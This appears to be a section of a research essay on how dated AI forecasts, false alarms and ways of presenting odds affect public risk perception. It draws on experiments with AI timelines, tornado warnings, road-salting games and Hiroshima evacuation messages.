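All of this concerns worry rather than how fast people think AI is improving. Gallup's closest measure of beliefs about AI's ability is a set of questions, asked in 2023 and 2026, on whether AI does various tasks better or worse than people. The share saying AI is worse fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of that change went to the view that AI is about as good as a person, and the share who think it is better barely rose. Overall, Americans still rate AI below people on every task. Three years of news moved these beliefs by a few points,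 while the share who think AI does more harm than good rose by eight points in one year.

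## Dated predictions and false alarms

A prediction that names a year gives people something definite to react to, but it can also turn out to be wrong. In the most direct experiment on AI so far, naming a nearer year did not make people more worried about their jobs. Disaster researchers have found mixed evidence on whether a false alarm weakens the next warning, and there is very little evidence on failed predictions about AI.

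### 2026, 2030 or 2060

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace people in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. One group read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. The fourth group got no date.

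Participants then estimated when automation would eliminate their own job and other people's, and said how sure they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that shorter timelines generally did not increase worry or support for these policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found them more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than people who hadn't read one, but no more supportive of the policies. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. It also describes people given shorter timelines as "slightly more anxious", presumably referring to a difference too small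 to distinguish from chance.

People's own estimates of when jobs would disappear hardly changed either, even though the dates they had read were up to 34 years apart. This counts against the idea that people's AI timelines simply follow whatever year they have just seen.

The experiment was too small to rule out modest effects. Suppose each group had about 610 people and half of those who saw no date were worried. The share worried in any one group that saw a date would have to differ from half by nearly six percentage points to be statistically significant, while the share in the three such groups combined would have to differ by only about 4.6 points. If every date raised worry by five points, the combined result would probably be significant, most of the separate results would not be, and one might be significant by chance. Menon and Zhang found roughly this pattern. This calculation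 is only an illustration, since people rated their worry rather than answering yes or no, but it is a reason not to make too much of the result for 2060.

### Whether 2060 was easier to believe

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have raised worry because it seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. This is plausible, given that the 2026 forecast had AI replacing teachers and nurses in less than three years. People who doubted that forecast were right, since AI has still had no large effect on employment. If 2030 also seemed too soon, that would fit results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose public members gave a median date of 2037 just for eight-hour software tasks.

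By contrast, *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that the median American forecast was for AGI to arrive in only two years. People who expect AGI that soon should have little trouble believing a 2026 date. But respondents may have been picturing a somewhat better chatbot, while the experiment's text described machines replacing nurses.

Menon and Zhang acknowledge that their experiment did not test how credible people found the forecasts, so it can't settle the matter. Researchers could ask participants how believable each date was and give some of them detailed reasons for the early date. If 2060 worried people because it was more credible, a well-argued early date should worry them too.

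### Other experiments on automation

Zhang had found something similar before ChatGPT existed. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies in which Zhang told people about the jobs that automation might eliminate. The participants did not change their views on trade or immigration or become more supportive of retraining. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quotes a similar conclusion from Zhang about policies to prepare workers for future disruption.

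The information did correct Zhang's participants' views of the threat to American jobs, as Ladreit (2022) notes in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*. In Ladreit's own experiment, 2,977 Americans read a newspaper-style story about a food manufacturer laying off a fifth of its workers. Some versions gave automation as the cause, and the control version gave no cause. People who read about automation became more anxious about American jobs in general but not about their own occupations, and they did not want more government help for workers.

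Ladreit's experiment compared two stories about layoffs, and it shows that blaming machines adds little to whatever effect layoffs have on people's politics. It didn't test whether layoffs themselves change people's politics. Support for some policies also had limited room to grow, because nearly 75% of the people who read the control story already favoured retraining and financial help.

A larger experiment did change what people wanted from government. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented political statement that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, with a promise to protect workers. Reading it raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 64%. An optimistic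 statement lowered the share by 2.6 points.

These statements gave no arrival dates, so the experiment is not a replication of Menon and Zhang's. It suggests that describing what AI will do to workers and how a government could respond may have more influence than giving an arrival year. But the larger sample also made small changes easier to detect, and an effect of 2.6 points would probably have gone undetected in the earlier experiment.

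People who wanted something done also often did not act on it. When Battiston and colleagues offered people real petitions on Change.org, almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% did.

All of this fieldwork took place before AI won a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad or solved a Millennium Prize Problem, so people might now find an early date easier to believe. *Anticipating AI*, a registered experiment on beliefs about AI progress, may provide newer evidence. It was due to run from July 2025 to September 2026, but its registry entry omits the design so that participants don't learn of it.

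A survey suggests that workers who use AI more also see a greater risk of losing their jobs to it. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked US workers for the probability that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%, with 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among those who did not. Within the same broad occupation and demographic group, workers who used AI ten more hours a week gave a probability 3.2 percentage points higher on average.

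This could be because people see what AI can do when they use it, as Hartley and colleagues suggest. But within any broad occupation, the people who use AI most may also have the jobs it could most easily take over. Individual estimates also varied a lot around the average. Of the workers who did not use AI on the job, 53% put their risk below 5%.

If 20% turns out to be far too high, many workers will have experienced a false alarm that they created themselves. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant change in layoffs or job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI.

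### Tornado warnings that come to nothing

According to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015), 74% of US tornado warnings over a five-year period were false alarms, meaning that no tornado touched down in the warned area while the warning was in force. The share of warnings that are false alarms is called the false alarm ratio.

Many forecasters worry about a false alarm effect, in which people stop believing or acting on warnings after too many have proved false. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter looked for this effect in records of US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios, other things being equal. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between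 areas, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher.

These are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter had no record of what anyone did when the sirens sounded. Areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that a statistical model doesn't account for, such as how many people have a cellar.

Trainor and colleagues studied behaviour more directly. Between 2008 and 2010 they telephoned 804 people in counties that had just had a tornado or a tornado warning, usually within a month, and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action, which is consistent with a false alarm effect. But a county's actual ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were.

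People in places with more false alarms apparently responded less, even though they didn't know their area had more. They may have picked up a local habit of ignoring sirens, or the counties may have differed for unrelated reasons. The weather service doesn't tell the public when a warning has proved false, so residents have to judge for themselves. They also disagreed about what "false alarm" means. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then failed to happen, while 35% described a warning that nobody should have issued. The survey is far from conclusive, because its response rate was 11% and its sample contained too many women and older people.

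Other researchers have found little or no false alarm effect. Trainor and colleagues cite work on floods and hurricanes, including a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of how people in the Carolinas responded to repeated evacuation orders. *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, also casts doubt on the fear that false alarms make the public complacent.

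An experiment can avoid the problem of comparing different places. In LeClerc and Joslyn's (2015) *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk ice. They received a temperature forecast and advice, and the researchers controlled how often the advice proved unnecessary. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the experiment had 354 participants and found a significant false alarm effect of moderate size. The experiment also tested adding a probability to the forecast as a possible remedy.

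Repetition may be an important part of the explanation. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes evidence that people treat an unlikely event as less likely when they learn its odds from repeated experience than when they read them as a percentage. After 20 nights of unnecessary salting, people may feel that a 5% chance of ice is no chance at all.

Something like this seems to have happened in Carnation, Washington, which has an alarm for the failure of an upstream dam. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the alarm went off falsely several times. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site on high ground and waited, but nobody else came. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. This is only one town's experience, but it shows how people can stop responding to alarms while they still live below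 the dam.

The hurricane results need not contradict this. People can follow a hurricane on television for days and see it turn away, so they may conclude that the forecasters were nearly right. *False alarms and close calls* argues that the official figures misrepresent how many warnings are false alarms. If a tornado touches down just outside the warned area, the records count the warning as a failure, but someone who saw the tornado would probably trust the next warning more.

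### Iben Browning's earthquake

The closest parallel to a dated AI forecast may be an earthquake prediction. Large earthquakes struck the area around New Madrid, Missouri, in the winter of 1811–12, and geologists expect more. Iben Browning, a consultant with a doctorate in zoology, announced that tidal forces would create a 50% chance of a major earthquake there within a few days of 3 December 1990.

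That October, a panel of earthquake scientists publicly rejected the prediction, but many people took it seriously. Schools closed across the region, and many reporters went to New Madrid to wait for the earthquake, which did not happen.

The quiet week did not prove Browning wrong, since he had given an even chance that nothing would happen. Suppose a resident gave Browning's method a 10% chance of working, and thought a quake that week had a 50% chance if the method worked and almost no chance otherwise. After the week passed, the resident should have lowered that 10% to about 5%, which is (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9). The geologists' estimate of the danger over the coming decades should have stayed the same, because they had never predicted an earthquake that week.

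A resident might instead have concluded that earthquake warnings in general are nonsense. Trainor and colleagues include Erwin Atwood and Ann Marie Major's 1998 research on the response to Browning among several studies suggesting that false alarms have little effect on how people see later warnings. This is mildly encouraging, but Browning was an outsider whom the experts had rejected in advance, so people could easily dismiss him without dismissing them. When the head of an AI laboratory misses a date, the public can't separate the prediction from the experts as easily.

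### Y2K and successful prevention

Some warnings look false because people acted on them. In the 1990s many computers stored years as two digits, so they would have treated 2000 as 1900. Governments and firms spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing the fault, known as Y2K. When few serious failures occurred on 1 January 2000, many people decided the danger had been exaggerated.

This is the preparedness paradox, in which good preparation prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed. The fault could still do damage where it survived. In Sheffield, England, a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them got wrong assessments of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

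Sceptics reasonably reply that countries such as Italy and South Korea spent much less and had few problems too. These countries may have benefited from software that American firms had already corrected, or relied less on old systems. Still, their experience suggests that some of the money spent elsewhere was wasted. The warning was probably right about the fault but too pessimistic about how much would break.

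The same difficulty will arise with AI. Suppose experts warn that insurers will lay off half their claims handlers by 2030, and the government responds by requiring a person to approve every claim refusal. If most handlers still have their jobs in 2030, the forecast will look like a false alarm, even if it would have come true without the law. The slowdown that some company leaders asked for in 2026 would have a similar effect on predictions of what AI will be able to do.

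But a forecaster who predicts a catastrophe every year could use the paradox to excuse every failure, by claiming that the warning prevented it. With Y2K, engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch the computer fail, so they had direct evidence of what they were preventing. A forecaster who claims that a policy averted mass unemployment should have comparable evidence, such as heavy job losses in a similar country without the policy. Prevention is unlikely to explain why most of the AI predictions that have missed their dates so far did so, because governments had done little to slow AI down.

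### AI forecasts that moved

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far exceeds human ability. By November 2025 Kokotajlo was saying that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and giving a date of around 2030.

The change was smaller than it looks, because 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year rather than their median. Kokotajlo's median when the scenario came out was 2028. The most likely year can move later even when a forecaster has made no mistake. For example, a forecaster might give an event a 30% chance of happening in 2027, 25% in 2028, 20% in 2029 and 25% at some later date or never. If 2027 passes without the event, the chance for 2028 rises to 36% (0.25 divided by 0.7). The most likely year has then moved from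 2027 to 2028 and the median from 2028 to 2029, just because time has passed.

A forecast that keeps slipping is more suspicious. One check is to compare how far the predicted date has moved with how much time has passed. If a forecaster says "three years away" in 2024 and again in 2027, the event has come no closer. By this standard, Kokotajlo's revision put the event further away, since the median moved about two years later in seven months.

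Most other forecasts have instead moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that on Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, the expected wait for AGI shrank from 50 years to five. They acknowledge that individual forecasters occasionally move their dates later, but the overall shift to earlier dates also appears in expert surveys and in models based on computing power. These sources are not fully independent, because forecasters read one another's forecasts.

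It therefore helps to separate errors about the date from errors about the direction. If AI takes over AI research in 2030, people who said 2027 will have been three years early but will have understood what was coming better than people who said it would never happen. Todd's rule that what company leaders promise in six months tends to take six to 18 also describes predictions that come true late. A forecast that is three years too early still helps the insurance clerk decide whether to train for another 20 years of work in claims handling, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to resign this spring.

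A prediction that seems late may also be wrong about where AI is heading. No missed date can disprove the claim that something will still happen later, and people made that claim about AI for decades after the Dartmouth workshop. Forecasters can make it testable by naming something that should happen sooner. For example, if AI is on course to handle most insurance claims by 2032, it should probably handle simple windscreen claims without supervision by 2028.

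Some of the largest errors have been forecasts of slow progress. AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open mathematics problem, and AI solved one less than two years later. Ajeya Cotra decided after only about two months that a forecast for the end of 2026 was too low. These errors are closer to missed events, such as a tornado that arrives without a warning, than to false alarms. Trainor and colleagues cite research linking both kinds of error to lower trust in the weather service, so always predicting a late date doesn't necessarily protect the public's trust in a forecaster.

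Until AGI arrives, a forecast of its date can be shown to be wrong only if it was too early. A forecast of 2090 may turn out to be far too late, but no one can show that yet. People who remember a series of failed AGI predictions have therefore seen a biased sample of the errors, which leaves out the forecasts that were too late.

### Whether missed dates have cost belief

No survey discussed so far measured whether people lost faith in AI forecasts after a predicted date passed, but the available trends don't suggest a large loss. Elon Musk had suggested that AI might exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, yet the public's rating of AI's eventual impact rose slightly between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The share of Americans who think AI will reduce jobs also rose. Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell by four points in a year, but people have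 many reasons to distrust companies besides their forecasts.

These trends can't rule out a false alarm effect. AI improved a lot over the same period, which could have raised belief by more than the missed dates lowered it. Most people have probably never heard of most of the predictions, so those predictions can't have made them complacent. The people most at risk of a false alarm effect may be those who follow AI closely enough to see a new date every few weeks. Their experience is more like the repeated nights of road salting than like a single hurricane that turns away.

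A follow-up to Menon and Zhang's experiment could test whether a missed date makes people doubt later forecasts. In March 2024, one group read that AI would replace workers across many professions in 2026, and another read that this would happen in 2060. The year 2026 is nearly over. If the researchers can still reach the participants, they could show all of them a new forecast for 2030 and ask how much they believe it. If the 2026 group believed it less than the 2060 group, the missed date would be the likely cause, because participants were assigned to groups at random. Many participants will have forgotten what they read, so the researchers should first remind a random half of each group.

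A new experiment could compare the effects of both kinds of error. One group would read about a prediction that AI failed to meet, a second about a forecast that AI beat by decades, a third about both, and a fourth about neither. Everyone would then estimate when AI will do most office work. The third group matters most, because the real record contains both kinds of error. If its dates were much later than the fourth group's, that would suggest that people give more weight to predictions that were too early than to ones that were too late.

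## Messages that have made risk perception more accurate

Giving people the odds of an event, rather than just forecasting that it will or won't happen, can make their beliefs more accurate. The evidence for this comes mainly from weather research. Most studies of warnings instead measure how worried people become or whether they say they will evacuate, and a message can increase both while making beliefs less accurate.

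Suppose a river has a 10% chance of flooding a street this weekend, and residents think the chance is 30%. A frightening leaflet that raises their estimate to 50% will probably get more of them to pack a bag, so a researcher who counts packed bags will call it a success. Comparing the residents' estimates with the forecast would show that the leaflet made those estimates less accurate. Asking residents how worried they are, or whether they plan to leave, wouldn't show this.

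Few studies compare people's perception of a risk with the known risk, and fewer report how much accuracy improved. Craig, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures*, searched for research reviews about helping people understand risks and found 17. Twelve were about health, and only one of the 17 estimated how much the methods had improved understanding.

Advice for campaigners can neglect accuracy too. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide for people who work on catastrophic risks, reasonably calls "inform people about AI risk" too vague a goal. It suggests instead informing people so that they choose careers in reducing the risk, but that is a goal about behaviour. A goal about accuracy might be to double the number of readers who can state the range of experts' forecasts.

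### What disaster researchers put in a warning

Mileti and Peek recommend that every warning cover the hazard, the location, what to do, how much time there is and who is speaking. In their example of a nuclear accident, officials should explain that rising pressure could cause an explosion and that radioactive material would then drift downwind like a cloud, rather than just announce that material may escape. People who understand this can see why they should close the car windows as they leave.

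Officials should describe the danger area by its streets and name the safe areas, because people outside the danger area sometimes leave too and block the roads. They should give a route and a destination, since some people may think "evacuate" means going out to the front yard, and a deadline for being past the county line. Because people trust different sources, the warning should come from a mix of them, such as the mayor, local scientists and the Red Cross.

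Mileti and Peek also want warnings to be specific, consistent, clear and accurate, and to sound certain even when the situation is ambiguous. Officials can do this honestly by admitting what they don't know about the danger while being firm about their decision. For example, they might announce that they can't know whether a reactor will explode, but that they have decided to evacuate everyone within two miles.

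The evidence for these recommendations is uneven. Mileti and Peek cite a study of Mount St. Helens in which people who received detailed information saw more risk and were more likely to protect themselves, and another of families who did nothing after vague warnings. Their case for consistency relies partly on the reasons Three Mile Island evacuees gave for leaving. They also report that a confident tone makes people more likely to believe and comply with a warning, but that tone would presumably make a false warning more believable too.

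The phone alert experiments described by the National Academies support the recommendations about advice and timing. The researchers also concluded that alerts would work better if they gave the time left before impact rather than the time the alert expires.

Researchers disagree about how long warnings should be. Mileti and Peek found no evidence that a warning had ever been too long to hold people's attention. But the National Academies cite later research in which people under stress read only a few words of messages like phone alerts and were unlikely to open links.

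*Creating effective flood warnings*, a review, identifies 21 elements of a flood warning, some with much better evidence than others. Pescaroli, Dryhurst and Karagiannis (2025), in *Bridging gaps in research and practice for early warning systems*, point out that early studies were mostly qualitative and focused on the United States, and that many later ones covered a single city or hazard. Advice that worked for one hazard in one place may not work elsewhere or for other hazards, and may be even less likely to work for AI.

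### Odds instead of yes or no

Some of the most detailed evidence on probabilities comes from a version of the road-salting game that LeClerc ran with 304 students for a dissertation supervised by the psychologist Susan Joslyn. Each student managed a firm that kept a town's roads free of ice for 120 imaginary nights. Salting cost $1,000 a night. If the firm didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, it paid a $6,000 penalty. Salting was therefore cheaper on average when the chance of freezing was above one in six (1,000 divided by 6,000), or about 17%. Students who did well won a few real dollars.

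All the students saw a forecast temperature, and one group saw nothing else. A second group also saw the percentage chance of freezing, a third saw the same chance as a number of nights out of 100, and a fourth saw a computer's advice on whether to salt. On half of the nights the temperature forecasts were fairly accurate, with an average error of 3.3°F, and on the other half the average error was twice that. Some students started with the accurate forecasts and others with the inaccurate ones.

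LeClerc scored each decision by what it would cost on average in the long run, so luck didn't affect the scores. The table shows how much more each group's decisions cost per night than the best possible decisions would have.

| What students saw | Accurate forecasts, seen first | Inaccurate forecasts, seen second | Inaccurate forecasts, seen first | Accurate forecasts, seen second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
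| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | $453 | $179 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | $382 | $169 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 | $452 | $165 |
| Temperature and nights out of 100 | $89 | $320 | $400 | $165 |

Among students who started with accurate forecasts, seeing the odds in either form cut the excess cost by roughly a third. Those who saw the odds also trusted the forecasts more. They salted less often than the other students when the chance of freezing was below 17% (on 16% of nights, compared with 26%) and more often when it was above 17% (77%, compared with 70%). A message that only made people more cautious would have increased salting in both cases, so this is good evidence that the odds helped students tell dangerous nights from safe ones.

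Seeing the odds didn't improve every decision. On nights with a 17% to 23% chance of freezing, when salting was just worthwhile, students who saw the percentage failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. Those who described a cut-off for salting put it at about 31% on average, which is far too high. Only two of the 155 students who saw the odds mentioned comparing the cost of salt with the penalty. People may therefore understand a probability and still not know how high it has to be before they should act.

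The forecast format made no significant difference for students who started with inaccurate forecasts. When they later received accurate forecasts, they also made worse decisions than students who had seen accurate forecasts first. Starting with inaccurate forecasts apparently made people less able or less willing to use accurate ones later.

The computer's advice didn't significantly improve decisions either, although following it every night would have produced the best possible score. This seems to contradict the finding that phone alerts should include instructions. One possible explanation is that the advice came without reasons. Mileti and Peek report that people tend to follow instructions only when the warning gives reasons that make sense to them. No group in this experiment saw both the advice and the odds, so it can't test that explanation.

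LeClerc inferred what students understood from their decisions. *The Impact of Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* (2024) tested understanding more directly. US tornado warnings mark an area on a map but don't give the chance of a tornado at each point inside it. In two experiments, researchers compared these maps with five ways of showing the chance. People who saw the chance understood better how likely a tornado was and trusted the warning more, although colour-coded maps caused some misunderstandings.

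Better understanding led to better decisions overall only when the edge of the warned area marked a chance of about 30%. When it marked a 10% chance, people who saw the odds decided correctly about sheltering more often where the chance was high but less often where it was low. The students who failed to salt at 20% seem to have made a similar mistake.

When forecasters don't give people good odds, people usually make up their own. Students most often said they would start salting at 34°F, two degrees above freezing, so they evidently allowed for error in a forecast that didn't mention any. Klockow and McPherson (2014) found something similar in experiments with 5,564 Americans, who read uncertainty into yes-or-no tornado warnings according to how far away the storm was.

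### When the danger is unlikely but severe

Many warnings about AI describe an outcome that is terrible but perhaps improbable, as do some British weather warnings. An amber warning from the UK's Met Office can mean a likely storm with moderate effects or an unlikely storm with severe ones. Taylor, Summers and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response*, showed wind warnings to 550 people in London and Yorkshire. Some saw only a colour, while others also saw a description of the likelihood and severity, with or without a chart.

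People who saw the descriptions gave the unlikely but severe storm the lowest ratings for likelihood, severity, concern, trust and willingness to take precautions. They were right to rate it as less likely. Rating it as less severe than the moderate storm may have been a mistake, but the question asked how severe they expected the effects to be, so they could reasonably have taken the low likelihood into account.

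The fall in trust is also ambiguous, because someone who reports little trust in a warning of an unlikely storm may just mean that they don't think the storm will come. This may be why the result differs from those for road salting and tornadoes, where giving people the odds raised trust. Another difference is that Taylor and colleagues compared likely storms with unlikely ones, whereas the other researchers compared warnings with and without odds.

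Anyone who honestly describes an AI disaster as unlikely should expect some readers to dismiss the risk. If the probability is in fact low, those readers are partly right, but they may still need help seeing why a small chance can justify a modest precaution.

### Numbers, ranges and deadlines

Words such as "likely" mean different things to different people. Craig and colleagues found that numbers generally improve understanding more than words do, and that using both may work best. Bar charts and icon arrays also help. Icon arrays are grids of small figures, with some coloured in to show how many people an event would affect.

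One review found that people often think the risk in a forecast is greatest at the end of the period it covers. They could easily make the same mistake about AI. An insurance clerk might read that AI has a 55% chance of handling most claims by the end of 2029 and conclude that nothing will happen until then. But if the chance is the same in each of the three years from 2027, it is about 23% in the first year alone, since the chance of it not happening in any of the three years is then 0.77 × 0.77 × 0.77, or about 0.45.

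Forecasters are often unsure of the probability itself. The review *Communications about uncertainty in scientific climate-related findings* found that people understood uncertain findings better when they saw a range with lower and upper limits and an explanation of why the findings were uncertain. People who were better with numbers or had stronger beliefs about climate change also understood more.

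Describing uncertainty only in words can lead some people to take more risk. In an experiment on temperature forecasts reported in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, between 32% and 41% of participants, depending on the forecast, made riskier choices when told that the forecaster had low confidence than when they knew nothing about the forecaster's confidence. Low confidence should have made them more careful, because the temperature could be further from the forecast in either direction. They may have taken "low confidence" as permission to ignore the forecast. "Experts are very uncertain about AI" could have the same effect on someone who would rather not think about it.

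### Describing what the storm will do

Impact-based warnings describe the effects of the weather to prevent mistakes like expecting mainly wind from Hurricane Sandy. The United Nations University's *What is impact-based early warning and why does it matter?* compares a standard warning of 50 millimetres of rain with an impact-based warning that low-lying neighbourhoods will probably flood and roads may become impassable.

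In 2015, researchers in New Zealand showed 1,364 people a warning about an imaginary windstorm. Half saw a standard warning based on wind speed, and half saw one based on the storm's expected impacts. According to *The influence of impact-based severe weather warnings on risk perceptions*, the impact-based warning may have been more effective at shaping how people saw the hazard. But an imaginary storm has no true level of risk, so the study can't show whether the warning made people's perceptions more accurate.

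Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues (2020), in *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making*, randomly sent people either standard or impact-based warnings of actual weather events. Those who received the impact-based warnings were no more likely to change their behaviour. People responded more when the event was closer, which the researchers attributed to fear of an imminent threat. The descriptions of impacts may have added little because most adults already know what a strong wind can do.

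This pattern seems fairly common. PreventionWeb's *How effective are impact-based warnings* describes the research as limited and mixed. It reports that perceived risk often rises, but that the effects on what people do are less clear.

Impact-based descriptions may be more useful for AI than for wind, because few people know what an AI score means for them. "An 80% time horizon of eight hours" is even harder to interpret than "50 millimetres of rain". But meteorologists have records of which streets flood after 50 millimetres of rain, and nobody has comparable records of which jobs change after a given test result. An impact-based warning about AI therefore has to forecast the effects of AI's capabilities as well as the capabilities themselves, and the forecast of effects may be much less reliable.

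### Hiroshima

After a landslide killed 75 people in Hiroshima Prefecture in 2014, the authorities worked hard to teach residents about disasters. The share who had checked their shelters and evacuation routes rose from 13.2% in 2015 to 57.2% in 2018. Yet when very heavy rain came in 2018, only 0.74% of people evacuated. Many of the others were probably in no danger, but knowing where to go seems to do little to make people leave.

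Ohtake (2021), in *Can nudges save lives?*, describes an attempt to find more effective messages. The researchers wanted to use neighbours' influence on each other, but they couldn't honestly tell residents that most of their neighbours had evacuated, because most hadn't. Instead, one message explained that people tend to evacuate when those around them do, so if you leave, you can save the lives of people close to you. A second gave the same explanation but warned that if you stay, you put others' lives at risk.

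A third message told anyone who had to stay at home to wear something that would help identify them. Two more messages described the food and blankets at shelters, one as something people would gain by going and the other as something they might miss by staying. A control group read the prefecture's usual advice to learn about disasters and make good decisions.

In the March 2019 survey, 23.2% of the control group said they would go to a shelter if the authorities advised evacuation. All five new messages raised this share. The warning about putting others at risk raised it most, to 39.5%, and the message about saving others raised it to 35.7%. The messages about supplies and identification raised it to between 31% and 34%.

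The researchers surveyed the same people again eight months later, and 76% replied. The message about saving others had the most lasting effects. People who had read it were about four percentage points more likely than the control group to say they would evacuate, and about five points more likely to have stored food and water or prepared an emergency kit. The harsher message no longer had a significant effect on intentions, though people who had read it were about four points more likely to have stored food and water. Of those who read the harsher message, 11% said it repelled them, compared with 3% for the gentler version.

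These lasting effects are small, and some are barely statistically significant. There were 25 comparisons (five messages and five outcomes), so two or three would be expected to pass the weakest significance threshold, 10%, by chance alone. But the message about saving others passed it on all five outcomes in at least one version of the analysis, which is harder to attribute to chance. The true effect of that message may be larger than measured, because the prefecture had begun using it too, and about 40% of people in every group knew of it.

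The messages made no detectable difference to how many people left home early. Of 4,214 respondents, 1,882 had received an alert at level 3 or above since June, and only 101 had evacuated in advance. No major disaster had occurred in that period, and with so few evacuees the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

A covid-19 experiment by some of the same researchers suggests such effects can fade quickly. They showed 4,241 people the same messages four times between April and August 2020. A message about protecting people close to you reduced contact with others by the second survey, about a week after the first, but had no detectable effect in the third and fourth.

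None of the Hiroshima messages stated the chance of a landslide, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people's beliefs became more accurate. A decision to leave probably reflected a more accurate belief if the resident lived on a steep slope, but a less accurate one if they lived on safe, flat ground. The table sorts the main experiments by what the researchers measured.

| Outcome measured | Study | Result |
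|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of beliefs | Lammers and colleagues, on covid-19 cases | Learning about doubling made estimates more accurate |
| Accuracy of beliefs | *The Impact of Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* | Seeing the odds improved understanding of how likely a tornado was |
| Decisions scored against a known risk | LeClerc | Seeing the odds helped, unless inaccurate forecasts came first |
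| Perceived risk | *The influence of impact-based severe weather warnings on risk perceptions* | Describing impacts may have influenced perceptions more |
| Perceived risk and intentions | Taylor and colleagues | Both were lowest for an unlikely but severe storm |
| Intentions | Ohtake, first survey | All five messages increased willingness to go to a shelter |
| Reported preparations and evacuation | Ohtake, eight months later | Two messages slightly increased preparations, but none detectably affected early evacuation |
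| Behaviour in real weather | Weyrich and colleagues | Describing impacts made no difference |

### Experiments on AI

The AI experiments discussed so far mostly measured worry or policy preferences, which don't show whether people's expectations became more realistic. Menon and Zhang asked when jobs would disappear, but had no known answer to compare the estimates with.

A newer study, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), will measure a wider range of beliefs. The experiment was registered for June 2026 with a planned 1,500 participants. Each would watch a video about how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or, for the control group, an unrelated idea from economics. The researchers would then ask about jobs, incomes and policy, and offer participants the chance to sign up for training. For half of the participants, the questions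 would begin with a phrase about advances in AI, to test whether just mentioning AI changes the answers. The registry entry lists no results yet, and none of its listed outcomes is a belief about how fast AI is improving.

Testing the accuracy of people's beliefs is harder for AI than for the weather because experts disagree so much about AI. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 81%. A message that moved everyone to the experts' median forecast would give people an accurate idea of expert opinion, but it could still leave them expecting too little progress. This would have happened with FrontierMath, because by September 2026 AI had already passed the experts' median forecast for 2030.

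Researchers can avoid relying on experts by asking people to forecast whether events will happen within a few months. These forecasts are commonly scored by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose someone raises a forecast from 20% to 50% because of a chart of AI progress. Their score improves from 0.64 to 0.25 if the event happens, but worsens from 0.04 to 0.25 if it doesn't. Over many such questions, the chart makes them more accurate only if more than 35% of the events happen. A chart that always raises people's forecasts would therefore appear to improve accuracy in a year of fast progress and reduce it in a slow one.

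An experiment along these lines could show one group the median expert forecast, a second the full range of forecasts with the reasons experts disagree, a third a chart of past progress, a fourth a demonstration of a leading model, and a fifth nothing. Everyone would then forecast several AI test results due within three months, including some from tests on which most experts expect AI to do badly. If the demonstration raised people's forecasts for every test, including those on which AI then did badly, it would have impressed them without helping them judge what AI can do.

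### Rewriting a vague warning

A typical vague warning might be "AI will soon transform office work, and everyone needs to be ready." It doesn't specify the change, the jobs, the date or the source, and it gives no usable advice. The version below follows the research as closely as possible, but its specialists, probabilities and dates are invented.

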